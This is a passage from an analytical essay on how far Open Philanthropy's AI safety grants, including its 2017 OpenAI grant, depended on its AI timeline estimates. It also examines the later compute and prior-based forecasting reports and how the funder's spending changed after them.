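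Open Philanthropy mentioned a date in only one of its reasons. It thought the cause would be disproportionately important if transformative AI came "sooner than expected (within 20 years, or perhaps even sooner)". In that case, it thought OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups working only on reducing risk. "Sooner than expected" suggests that Open Philanthropy's central estimate was later than 2037. The argument therefore relied on the chance of early arrival rather than a median estimate.

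### The case without the 20-year premise

Open Philanthropy would have had a reason to fund someone in industry even if it had thought transformative AI was almost impossible before 2037. Karnofsky gave that reason at an event transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell San Francisco Research Event June 6, 2017* (2017). He said there was a playbook for building an academic field, but that many of the best people and jobs, and much of the prestige, were in industry, where his organisation had "no idea how to make a difference". It couldn't make a grant to Google Brain, one of Google's AI research teams, but it could make one to OpenAI.

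Karnofsky did not mention timelines in that answer. The question was whether OpenAI might contribute to a bad outcome, so the omission is only weak evidence that timelines didn't matter. But his explanation doesn't depend on when advanced AI arrives. If safety research needs to become a normal career in industry, a funder could reasonably start on that 40 years ahead.

The board seat would have been much less valuable, however. Influence over OpenAI's approach to safety matters most if OpenAI is still a leader when transformative AI arrives, and still has the habits it formed while Karnofsky was on the board. OpenAI had announced itself only 15 months before the grant. According to OpenAI (2024), its leaders and Musk had agreed by the summer of 2017 that it needed a for-profit company. Because OpenAI was changing so quickly, the grant was a poor way to gain influence over the 2050s.

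The case for choosing OpenAI in particular also looks weaker if Open Philanthropy had expected transformative AI to be far off. The two organisations would still have shared values and both been in San Francisco. But Open Philanthropy was looking for organisations "explicitly working toward" transformative AI, and with longer timelines it would have had less reason to care which company was ahead in 2017.

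The size of the $30 million OpenAI grant probably depended most on the 20-year premise. OpenAI's other revenue removed an objection to a large grant but wasn't a reason to make one. The difficulty of long-range planning was a reason to stay close to OpenAI, but a smaller grant might have achieved that. OpenAI's importance to the field is a better reason, but of the reasons listed, only the 20-year premise explains why OpenAI should matter so much more than organisations devoted to safety. Without that premise, Open Philanthropy might well have made a smaller grant. However, $30 million may have been the amount needed to count as a major backer, in which case the premise would have affected whether Open Philanthropy made the grant but not how large it was.

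### Personal ties

Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were researchers at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

These ties could also explain why Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI. It had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading candidates "based in large part" on its technical advisers' views, and two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. It also considered the informal relationships between its staff and OpenAI's an advantage because they would help communication.

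The ties and the timeline premise are hard to separate, since Amodei had also helped shape Karnofsky's 10% judgement. If Amodei was too optimistic, that could have inflated both the estimate and the apparent importance of his own laboratory. Open Philanthropy did consult people with less reason to favour OpenAI. Karnofsky said that he and his colleagues had discussed the pros and cons extensively with the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, among others. He did not say what advice they gave.

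### Did the grant buy validation?

*An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) argues that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI more than money for its board seat. Some people thought the seat was cheap, because $30 million was only about 3% of the money OpenAI expected to have. Hoffman argued that if the money didn't mean much to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public support for it as a safety project. He called this "mutual validation".

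A commenter called Aceso Under Glass asked for evidence that OpenAI needed anyone's approval, since it already had funding, famous founders and all the talent it wanted. The commenter also suggested two other explanations, but admitted to making them up. Perhaps OpenAI would have given Open Philanthropy a seat for free, but charged for it to make turning others away easier. Or perhaps Open Philanthropy wanted to spend $30 million on AI and no one else could absorb that much. Hoffman replied that the second explanation contradicted Open Philanthropy's statement that the case for the grant depended on the partnership.

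Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI's $1 billion consisted of pledges, so $30 million in cash might be a significant sum. Hoffman thought this made the grant look worse, because Open Philanthropy would then be substantially expanding an organisation that he believed was increasing the risk. A third commenter said they had never heard anyone treat the partnership as proof that OpenAI was serious about safety. Hoffman said he worried more that newcomers a year later would see the grant as an endorsement.

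Hoffman's theory is mainly about what OpenAI gained. It doesn't explain why Open Philanthropy would lend its reputation to OpenAI rather than another organisation. The belief that OpenAI might soon be extremely important would explain this well, so both explanations could be true.

Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation paid for the grant, later gave a more mundane account, in which Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, invited Open Philanthropy to join in and would have had "no worries" if it declined. Moskovitz thought it was normal for a young organisation to give its major backers board seats. After rereading some messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he concluded that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round of money and created its for-profit company before 2019, and that its other funders might also have given more. He thought there was effectively no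 chance that OpenAI would have failed to start.

Moskovitz was defending his own grant against the charge that it had sped up AI, so he had a motive to play down its importance. Evidence from the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that the grant mattered more than he remembered. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in all (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026), so Open Philanthropy's grant was almost four-fifths as large. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter but stopped during the talks about OpenAI's future (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Altman testified that this left "an extremely short runway of cash" (The Verge, *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*, 2026). OpenAI then raised just under $50 million in 2018, half its target, with Good Ventures among the main donors.

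Musk seems to have stopped giving some months after March 2017, so Open Philanthropy could not have made the grant to replace his donations. It was paying mainly for access, as it said at the time.

### Other grants from 2016 to 2018

Open Philanthropy gave quite different reasons for its other early AI grants, and timelines hardly appear in them.

| Grant | Amount | Average per year | Timelines in the published reasons |
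|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016 | $5,555,550 over five years | $1.1 million | None |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2016 | $500,000 for one year | $0.5 million | A doubt about the research if transformative AI came within 20 years |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | $1.25 million | None |
| AI fellowships, 2018 | About $1,245,000 over five years | $0.25 million | None |

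Open Philanthropy relied on arguments about building a field when it funded the Berkeley centre. It argued that a well-funded centre at a major university would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and would help establish the subject within machine learning. Philanthropists' successful attempts to build fields had also often included new academic centres. Russell seemed more focused on the risks than any comparably senior academic that Open Philanthropy knew of.

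None of this depends on a 20-year horizon. But Open Philanthropy and Russell, who had discussed possible support several times, began to discuss a new centre more concretely only after AI became a major priority for 2016. Karnofsky said that priority depended on his judgement about timelines. If he was right, the grant, or at least its timing, could have depended on that judgement too, even though no one gave it as a reason.

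Timelines affected the 2016 grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute more directly, and they counted against the institute. Open Philanthropy had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for the institute to hire four to six more researchers. It first reviewed five of the institute's recent results, all from a highly theoretical programme called Agent Foundations. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics took part in the review, and Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research.

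The reviewers were mostly unimpressed. Open Philanthropy said its advisers found the total output comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. There was a "strong consensus" that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Three of the four advisers were the friends Karnofsky had consulted about timelines.

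Open Philanthropy decided against the larger grant and gave $500,000. Of the early grant decisions, this came closest to a refusal based on timelines, but Open Philanthropy also had other reasons. It thought the institute had made limited progress, and that the research had little potential compared with other work Open Philanthropy could support. It saw a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose a figure that would accurately signal its attitude.

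The next year Open Philanthropy more than doubled the annual amount. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) attributed this largely to a very positive review by an outstanding machine learning researcher. The review covered the institute's work on "logical induction", which is about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that are too hard to check. Open Philanthropy had also made more AI grants by then, so it was less worried about seeming to endorse the institute too strongly. Its advisers were still sceptical on balance, and it did not say that its view of timelines had changed.

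Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) described support for seven doctoral students, chosen from more than 180 applicants, with a broad mandate to work out which research was most valuable. A funder who expected transformative AI by 2023 would probably not have started with people who might still be students then. But the fellowship's five-year term is a common length for a doctorate, and Open Philanthropy kept it for the classes of 2020, 2021 and 2022. The term therefore rules out very short timelines as the main planning assumption, but it can't distinguish a 15-year horizon from a 50-year one.

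### Dewey's test

Daniel Dewey, who ran the AI programme, described a much larger role for timelines than most of the published reasons imply. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk to effective altruists, Dewey (2017) repeated Karnofsky's 10% estimate. He said his colleagues increasingly thought they could make the biggest difference if timelines were short, and that "a major criterion" for their work was whether it would be useful if artificial general intelligence arrived within about 20 years.

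Dewey's statement is better evidence than any of the recollections from 2025 because he was responsible for the programme, was describing its practice at the time, and made the statement shortly before Open Philanthropy launched the fellowships and renewed the institute's grant.

The planned fellowships easily passed Dewey's test, though. He thought a good outcome was much more likely if transformative AI arrived after professional fields had existed for some time than if it came early, before many people had spent their careers on the problem. Building those fields would obviously help over several decades, but he argued that it was also among the best ways to prepare for short timelines, because doctoral students already had many of the necessary skills and could start soon.

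A test like this affects grants mainly by excluding slow or very theoretical work. The Agent Foundations research seemed clearly to fail it, yet Open Philanthropy increased the institute's funding that October. The institute had also started a programme closer to ordinary machine learning, which might have done better on the test. But when Open Philanthropy explained the increase, it praised logical induction, which belonged to the theoretical programme. Dewey's criterion was evidently only one of several considerations, and a good enough review could outweigh it.

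### The internal record

The published reasons summarise an argument made elsewhere. For the grants to OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and for the fellowships, the investigator reviewed the public account but did not write it. Staff at OpenAI, Berkeley and the institute also saw the accounts of their own grants before publication, which may have discouraged blunt statements about why an organisation was or wasn't worth more money.

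Karnofsky described the private process at the June 2017 event. Open Philanthropy staff wrote up each proposed grant in a shared document, stating what they hoped for, what success would look like and how they would decide whether to renew the grant. They also made predictions with probabilities. Karnofsky and Cari Tuna then asked questions in the document and decided whether to approve the grant.

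Open Philanthropy's predictions about its grants probably wouldn't show on their own whether a grant depended on timelines, because staff could make the same predictions whatever they believed about AI progress by 2036. For the Berkeley centre, it published a prediction of a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one relevant technical adviser. Karnofsky said that predictions about AI grants would generally concern things like the number of people working on safety and the number of good papers.

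The questions and answers would be more useful, because the people approving a grant did not always share the investigator's reasons. Karnofsky and Tuna wanted to be convinced by about half of each programme officer's grants by dollar value. For another 40%, they only needed to see how they might agree if they knew more, and the last 10% was at the officer's discretion. Dewey could therefore have recommended a grant because it would help if AI came early, and Karnofsky and Tuna could have approved it because they trusted him.

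For the OpenAI grant, the relevant documents are the first proposal, any drafts with a different amount, and the comments Karnofsky and Tuna made before approving it. If someone had suggested $5 million and a colleague had replied that OpenAI could be decisive within 20 years, that would be good evidence that the grant's size depended on timelines. For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the notes from the day-long meeting after the 2016 reviews might show whether it lost the larger grant because of the 20-year scenario, or would have lost it anyway because of the reviewers' low opinion of its results.

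## Whether the reports could have changed the decision

The reports of 2020 and 2021 came too late to affect the early grants, but they could have affected later decisions. Carlsmith wrote that his colleagues considered AI timelines "decision-relevant for our grant-making" on AI risk, but he didn't say which answers would lead to which decisions. The research was a real input only if it could have produced an answer that would have changed Open Philanthropy's funding.

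### From the brain to a date

Carlsmith asked how much computing power would be enough to do everything a human brain can do, given the right software. He measured it in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs each second.

Carlsmith gave most weight to an estimate built up from the brain's cells. He started from roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and thought each neuron probably fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals crossing synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each signal gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought this would probably cover learning too, and that the brain's other kinds of signalling would add little.

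He compared this range with the results of other methods. One scales up from a part of the brain that computers can partly imitate. Using the retina, it gave anything from 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, depending on how the retina was modeled. Another calculates a maximum from the brain's energy supply and the physical limits on efficient computation. He only briefly discussed a fourth method, based on how fast information moves around the brain. Overall, he thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not enough for the brain's tasks, and saw a less than 10% chance that they need more than 10²¹.

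In 2020, a $10,000 chip could do about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and the $1 billion Fugaku supercomputer about 4×10¹⁷, so hardware as powerful as a brain probably existed already. Carlsmith gave no date for AI as capable as a brain. He warned that having the hardware didn't mean such AI was close, because someone would still have to create it, and training an AI system takes far more computation than running it.

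Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system with 2020 methods, and when a developer could afford it. Since nobody knew which natural process was the right comparison, she used six, which she called anchors, and weighted them by how plausible she found them.

The lifetime anchor compares the computation used in training with what a person's brain does from birth to age 32. That is about a billion seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would do about 10²⁴ operations, not much more than OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Cotra's median for this anchor was 10,000 times higher, because people's designs are usually less efficient than nature's and because a very low figure would imply that existing AI systems should already have been transformative. At the other extreme, the evolution anchor counts the computation done by all nervous systems since the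 first neurons.

Three "neural network" anchors together had most of the weight. In all three, the system is assumed to do roughly as much computation as a brain, and the amount of training data it needs is estimated from how existing AI systems scaled. They differ in the "horizon length", which is roughly how much experience the system needs before it is possible to tell whether a change to it was an improvement. This might be a second for labelling a photograph and months for running a scientific project. The genome anchor also starts from the brain's processing power, but the system is assumed to have only as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes.

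| Anchor | Weight | Median computation needed with 2020 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ operations |
| Neural network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 15% | 10³¹ |
| Genome | 10% | 3×10³³ |
| Neural network, horizon up to 12 days | 30% | 3×10³⁴ |
| Neural network, horizon up to 32 years | 20% | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ |
| More than any anchor suggests | 10% | No figure |

The weights come from a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. The amounts come from Cotra's list, as a commenter quoted it in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. Epoch AI gives 10³² and 10³⁷ for the shortest and longest horizons, so these medians are accurate to within a factor of ten at best.

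To estimate a date, Cotra projected three trends. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. She also assumed that after 2025, the most anyone would spend on training one system would double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. Her model gave about an 8% chance that someone could afford to train a transformative system before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded her median to 2050.

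Carlsmith's result could have changed this forecast a great deal. If matching a brain took 10²¹ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁵, five of the six anchors would rise at least a millionfold. On Cotra's assumptions, the computation a developer could afford after 2025, adjusted for better algorithms, would double about 1.3 times a year. At that rate, developers would meet those anchors at least 15 years later, and the delay would be longer once spending reached its limit.

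### Forecasts from other technologies

In his report on semi-informative priors, Davidson treated AI research as a series of trials, each of which might produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task about as well as a person. The forecaster picks a probability of success for the first trial and lowers it as the failures add up. Davidson almost entirely ignored brains and computer chips.

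The best-known version of this method is Laplace's rule of succession. After n years of failure, it gives the chance of success within the next m years as m / (n + m + 1). If the count starts in 1956, when AI research got its name, there had been 64 years of failure by 2020, and the chance of success by 2036 would be 16/81, or about 20%.

The rule also implies that researchers had a 50% chance of succeeding in the first year. In a comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson evidently explained that he rejected it mainly because it follows from such aggressive assumptions about the first few years. He also looked at other technologies to judge a reasonable starting chance. This choice greatly affects the result. With an invented starting chance of 1 in 100, the same method gives 16/179, or about 9%, by 2036.

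Davidson's own estimate was 8%, which he said would fall to about 4% if 2028 ended without artificial general intelligence. His higher estimates came from expecting resources for AI research to grow unusually fast, so each year would contain more trials.

Davidson's report on explosive growth was more about how much AI could matter than when it would arrive. The richest economies have grown by about 2% a year since 1900, and he found it plausible that this rate could rise tenfold by 2100 if AI could replace workers in most jobs. An economy could build more AI workers much faster than it can raise and educate people. He published reviews by economists, some of them sceptical, with his replies. If the reviewers had persuaded him that such growth was impossible, Open Philanthropy would have lost some of its reason to think AI could matter as much as the Industrial Revolution, whenever it arrived.

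### The 2020–2021 forecasts and the 10% floor

Only two of the four reports can be compared with Karnofsky's 2016 judgement, because Carlsmith's report and the one on explosive growth gave no probability for 2036.

| Forecast | What would have to happen by 2036 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016 | Someone develops transformative AI | At least 10% |
| Cotra, 2020 | Someone can afford the computation to train it | About 15% |
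| Davidson, 2021 | Someone develops artificial general intelligence | About 8% |

Cotra's event could happen well before Karnofsky's, because a developer who can afford a training run still has to design the system, train it and put it to use. She thought her model overstated the chance of very early arrival, since it left out obstacles such as regulation. But the model covered only one route to transformative AI, and someone might find a cheaper one. Cotra later said the model's results were close to her overall view at the time.

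Davidson's 8% is roughly consistent with the 10% floor because it covers a shorter period. Karnofsky's 20 years began in 2016, and four of them had passed by the end of 2020. If the chance is the same every year, someone who gave 10% for the full 20 years should have given about 8% for the remaining 16. Davidson's figure was also for artificial general intelligence, which is probably a stricter standard than transformative AI.

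Both forecasts roughly agreed with the old judgement. Open Philanthropy's staff could have reached this result by testing the view honestly and finding it about right, or by writing up a view the organisation was not going to give up, and we can't tell from the agreement which they did. Karnofsky had predicted that a thorough investigation would support him, but the prediction coming true is to his credit only if the investigators could have proved him wrong.

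### The value of a forecast

A report that leaves a budget unchanged may still have been worth commissioning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder plans to spend $50 million on AI work and is considering a study of how likely transformative AI is to arrive within 20 years. The funder sees a 25% chance that the researchers will put the probability at 2%, a 50% chance that they will put it at 10%, and a 25% chance that they will put it at 18%, and it will adopt their estimate. The good done by a dollar of AI work is proportional to this probability, and at 4% it equals the good done by a dollar spent elsewhere.

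| Result | Chance of this result | Value of $50 million spent on AI | Value if spent elsewhere | Gain from knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | $25 million | $50 million | $25 million |
| 10% | 50% | $125 million | $50 million | None |
| 18% | 25% | $225 million | $50 million | None |

Without the study, the funder's average estimate is 10%, so it would spend the money on AI. Only the 2% result would make it move the money elsewhere, which would save $25 million of value. Since that result has a one-in-four chance, the study is worth $6.25 million before anyone knows what it will find.

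Three times out of four, though, the study's result would support continuing the funding. The research would still not be a formality, even if it looked like one to an outsider who saw a 10% estimate and an unchanged budget.

Now suppose that AI work breaks even at 1% instead of 4%. At 2%, a dollar of it would be worth two dollars spent elsewhere. No possible result would change where the money goes, so the study would be worth nothing for this decision, however careful the researchers were. The two funders would commission the same study, read the same result and make the same grants. They differ only in their break-even points, and Open Philanthropy never published one.

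In 2016, Karnofsky said AI would "probably" still have been a focus area without his belief that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was above 10%. This suggests that the probability needed to justify keeping AI as a focus area was below 10%, though he didn't say how far below. The probability needed to justify AI's rank among focus areas, or its share of new money, was probably higher, so a low estimate was more likely to affect those decisions.

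A real funder might also not fully believe the study. A funder that gave equal weight to its old estimate of 10% and a new one of 2% would end up at 6%, above the 4% break-even point, and leave the money where it was. People in the 2025 discussion disagreed about how much weight Cotra's method deserved. Shah called it the worst way to predict timelines except for all the others, and thought someone who began with only vague opinions could reasonably change their mind a lot because of it. Another commenter answered that even the best available argument can be too improbable to shift anyone's view much. By 2020 Karnofsky had been thinking about timelines for at least five years, so his opinions were hardly vague, and one report might have moved him less than it would have moved a newcomer.

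The example also leaves out the option of spending more. With a fixed budget, the 18% result is useless, but Open Philanthropy was deciding how to divide a growing one. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, someone who was evidently Kokotajlo told Cotra (2021) he suspected that even moving everyone's median from 2050 to 2032 wouldn't matter much, because people choose what to work on mainly for other reasons, such as how neglected a problem is and whether it suits them. Cotra replied that it "would make a difference to Open Phil's prioritization", and that her colleagues were trying to do projects that could convince them of much shorter timelines than hers.

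Her reply is the clearest statement from the time that a different answer would have had consequences, but it was about an earlier date, and she gave no amounts. Her reply also suggests that Open Philanthropy was looking harder for reasons to expect AI sooner than for reasons to expect it later.

### Why a funder might ignore the median

Two forecasters could both give transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, even if one had a median arrival year of 2050 and the other 2090. A funder preparing for arrival by 2036 would have the same reason to act on either forecast.

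Shah and Shlegeris both thought Open Philanthropy had concentrated on the possibility that AI arrives early because fewer people would be working on the risks by then, making the outcome easier to influence. If AI arrives late, later researchers will also know what the systems look like, so their work may replace much of today's research on the risks.

Preparing too early is also easier to correct than preparing too late. A funder that prepares for AI in 2036 wastes some money if it arrives decades later but has time to adjust, whereas one that prepares for 2070 has no second chance if AI arrives in 2036. Shah even said that timelines weren't especially important for technical work "beyond 'could be soon'", and that discussing them often polarised people and wasted time.

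For a funder who reasons this way, the useful figures in the reports were the probabilities of early arrival, 15% from Cotra and 8% from Davidson. Cotra's median of 2050, which Yudkowsky later blamed for controlling Open Philanthropy's grants, could have been decades later without changing such a funder's decision. The 10% floor was also a claim about early arrival, so it was the right kind of number to test.

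Early arrival is easier to influence only if the work has time to pay off. The funder therefore needs to know how much of the 15% falls in the next five years and how much in the ten after that, not just that AI could arrive soon.

The median also matters for how fast to spend. A dollar granted now can't be invested and granted in 2045, when there may be better projects. If AI will probably arrive in 60 years, a funder that spends nearly everything in the first ten is betting heavily on AI arriving early. Open Philanthropy might reasonably have ignored the median when choosing between two research proposals but considered it when setting the annual budget.

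### Whether the researchers were free to disagree

Carlsmith, Cotra and Davidson all worked for the organisation whose beliefs they were examining. Beckstead guided Carlsmith's project throughout, and Karnofsky commented on it. The project had grown out of arguments by Amodei, who had also influenced Karnofsky's original judgement. Cotra had help from Paul Christiano, another Open Philanthropy adviser, who was also her fiancé, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's review *Biological Anchors* (2022).

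These ties could have made it awkward to conclude that AI was far off. Carlsmith acknowledged a related problem: he had chosen his interviewees partly through personal and professional connections, and the selection plausibly favoured experts who believed the brain needed less computing power. Lower estimates would make AI seem closer. He published notes of the conversations, with the experts' approval, so readers could at least see what they had told him.

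But some of the authors' choices made AI look further off. The main study Cotra used to estimate algorithmic progress found that the computation needed for one image-recognition task had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not yet aim directly at it as they can at a narrow, well-defined test. Karnofsky wrote in *Forecasting transformative AI* that her treatment of horizon lengths was "definitely erring in a conservative direction". Some of the report's technical reviewers also thought it was too conservative.

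If Cotra had wanted to make AI look as urgent as possible, she could have left these adjustments out. But a very early date might also have been unwelcome, so her caution doesn't show that she was free from pressure. As Shah recalled, the vast majority of people then believed that artificial general intelligence was a long way off, and they might have found 2030 easier to dismiss than 2050. Karnofsky admitted to an "intuitive preference" for erring on the conservative side, even though he thought the report's forecast was more likely to be too late than too early.

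Davidson's 8% is better evidence that Open Philanthropy's researchers were free to reach their own conclusions, because the organisation published an employee's central estimate that was lower than the minimum its leader had given. For the reasons above, the result wasn't very uncomfortable for Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky could treat it as a rough starting point that ignored everything specific about AI. An estimate of 1% would have tested the organisation's openness more, but none of the published reports gave one.

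A low estimate would also have been easy to dispute. In her 2021 answers, Cotra said that most large, lasting disagreements about timelines come from intuitions about how much weight to give different considerations, and that facts or better models rarely settle them. Her own weights were judgements of this kind. Putting all the weight on evolution and the longest horizon would have given a much smaller chance of arrival by 2036, but Karnofsky could have answered that those weights were wrong.

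### How the forecasts changed

In 2022, within two years of her first forecast, Cotra raised her estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from about 15% to 35%, and put the chance by 2050 at 60%. She had come to think that training with short horizons might be enough, and had seen AI improve surprisingly fast. Some of the increase came from lowering her bar for what counted as transformative, but the total increase was still much larger than the difference between Karnofsky's floor and her first estimate.

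Davidson corrected another part of Cotra's model, which had largely left out the help that AI would give to AI research before it became transformative. In his 2023 report on takeoff speeds, as Open Philanthropy summarises it, he asked how long it would take to get from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. According to Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), adding AI's help with research moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Open Philanthropy's staff could evidently publish work that contradicted the organisation's best-known forecast, at least when the new date was earlier.

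Open Philanthropy also paid outsiders to challenge its views on AI. In March 2023 it launched the AI Worldviews Contest, asking for new considerations about when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The panellists' initial estimates of the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%. Open Philanthropy received 135 entries and awarded six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000. It separately gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament, which it considered the best recent challenge to its views. The superforecasters in that tournament had badly underestimated spending on AI training.

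The winning essays disappointed many readers. One thought Open Philanthropy seemed to be deciding that AI was less urgent just when it had become more urgent. An entrant complained that five of the six winners were about risk and hardly any were about timing. Several people thought others had already refuted a winning essay that used interest rates to argue against AI arriving soon. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that nobody could tell which arguments the judges had found convincing, so readers wouldn't know what to do with the results.

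An organiser replied that the entries had not moved the judges' views "a ton". The judges had wanted the best challenges to their own position, so he wasn't surprised that the winners were more sceptical of the risks than the judges were. This is a fair defence of the prizes, but his reply means the contest did little to change the beliefs behind the grants. A commenter in the 2025 discussion thought Open Philanthropy ran the contest only because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had started a similar one and then collapsed.

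Marius Hobbhahn entered an essay arguing that Cotra's method should give shorter timelines, but it didn't win. When a reader listed overlooked entries after the results came out, the essay had received only one comment. In his 2026 review, Alexander credits Hobbhahn, evidently for the same essay, with correctly guessing that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. Hobbhahn had two more years of data than Cotra did. The judges didn't have hindsight, but they passed over exactly the sort of correction the contest was meant to find.

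Alexander thought Cotra's main mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress. He relied on John Crox's 2025 comparison of the forecasts' inputs with what had happened since 2020. Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and the price of computation, but they expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, they expected the effective computation available for training to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. When Crox put the newer numbers into Davidson's model, he got a date of 2030.

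Cotra had warned readers that she had done very little research on this input and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. More time might not have been enough, because she knew of only one other systematic study, and even the unadjusted rate in the study she used, a halving every 16 months, is a gain of only about 70% a year.

Not everyone agrees that her date was wrong. Barnett's own median for the economic acceleration she defined was still around 2045 in late 2025.

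Alexander's review is some evidence against Yudkowsky's suggestion that the method was bound to produce a date about 30 years away. Changing the inputs moved the median forecast from 2043 to 2030, and one input accounted for most of the change. With better data in 2020, Cotra could have told her colleagues that transformative AI was probably about ten years away. The research could therefore have surprised them, but the accuracy of the forecasts doesn't show whether that surprise would have changed Open Philanthropy's funding.

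Only evidence from before the results could answer this question. A planning document from 2019 or early 2020 might list several possible findings with a budget beside each. During the internal review of Cotra's draft in the summer of 2020, someone might also have asked what Open Philanthropy would do if the chance by 2036 came out at 2%, or at 40%. In early 2021 Cotra was also trying to estimate how much risk the "last long-termist dollar" could prevent. For that she would need a probability that AI arrives in time for the money to matter, and comparing her estimate with other uses of the money would give a break-even point like the 4% in the example. If her working files included that comparison, they would show which forecasts would have changed the funding and by how much.

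## Whether funding changed after the reports

If the reports changed Open Philanthropy's plans, its AI spending should have differed from its earlier plans some time after September 2020. Spending grew a great deal, but the fastest growth on record came in 2022 and 2025, when Open Philanthropy had several other reasons to spend more.

### AI grants by year

Karnofsky gave AI totals in his early annual reviews. In the reviews for 2020 to 2023, he and Alexander Berger listed the main AI grants without adding them up. Berger, who became sole chief executive in 2023, published comparable figures again in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Those figures cover only technical AI safety, which leaves out policy work and most training programmes. According to Berger's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025), about half of the 2024 money went to benchmarks, which test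 what AI systems can do.

| Year | Amount | What it covers | Without the largest item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2 million | The Future of Life Institute grant | Nothing |
| 2016 | About $11 million | All AI grants | About $5.5 million without the Berkeley centre |
| 2017 | About $40 million | All AI grants | About $10 million without OpenAI |
| 2024 | $46 million | Technical AI safety only | About $21 million without benchmarks |
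| 2025 | $157 million | Technical AI safety only, over 200 grants | Not published |

In *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, Grilo (2022) fitted a straight line to the annual totals in the funder's grants database for the years in between. AI giving rose by about $9 million a year, although the line explained only 40% of the variation between years. Extended to 2025, the line gives $105 million. Technical grants alone were 50% more than that in 2025, so growth probably sped up after Grilo's data ended in mid-2022.

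One small programme shrank after the reports came out. Open Philanthropy awarded its AI fellows $2.3 million a year in 2019 and 2020, $1 million in 2021 and $1.8 million in 2022. The 2021 class was the first it chose after Cotra's draft, though it may have found fewer suitable students.

The database generally excludes grants by donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied a growing share of the funds that Open Philanthropy raised or directed, from about 15% in 2024 to over $200 million of roughly $1 billion in 2025. The database also lists some AI work under other headings, such as the programme that pays for AI safety courses and career advice, and leaves out grants that Open Philanthropy declined to make.

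Multi-year grants distort the totals further, because the whole sum counts in the year of the award. Spreading the OpenAI grant over its three years would cut the 2017 total to about $20 million and add $10 million to each of the next two. The year of an award can also be uncertain. Karnofsky counted the grant for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology among his recommendations for 2018, but Luke Muehlhauser listed it under 2019 in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, published in late 2020. It was the largest AI recommendation of its year, so moving it between years could change whether funding seems to have risen or fallen just before the reports.

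Muehlhauser's list covers grants made at least partly for AI governance, meaning the laws, policies and institutions that affect how AI turns out. It has two grants for 2019 and 17 for 2020, the year of the reports. This increase does not by itself show a surge in spending, because one of the two 2019 grants was the Georgetown grant. Muehlhauser wrote that annual spending in this area "fluctuates greatly" with staff time, and especially with which opportunities came up. He borrowed the wording of his definition of transformative AI from Cotra and credited her, so her work had reached the governance team by then, but he did not connect it to the amount the team spent.

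### The first plans after the reports

The best period for detecting an effect of the reports on funding runs from late 2020 to the end of 2021, when the reports were out but ChatGPT did not yet exist and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had not collapsed.

In April 2021 Karnofsky expected total giving of over $200 million for the year, the same figure as in his previous plan. He wanted to work out how quickly to increase giving, but the model his colleagues had built for this covered only near-termist causes. The worldview investigations team was moving on from timelines to the risks transformative AI might pose. It was also revising the values Open Philanthropy used to compare health and development grants.

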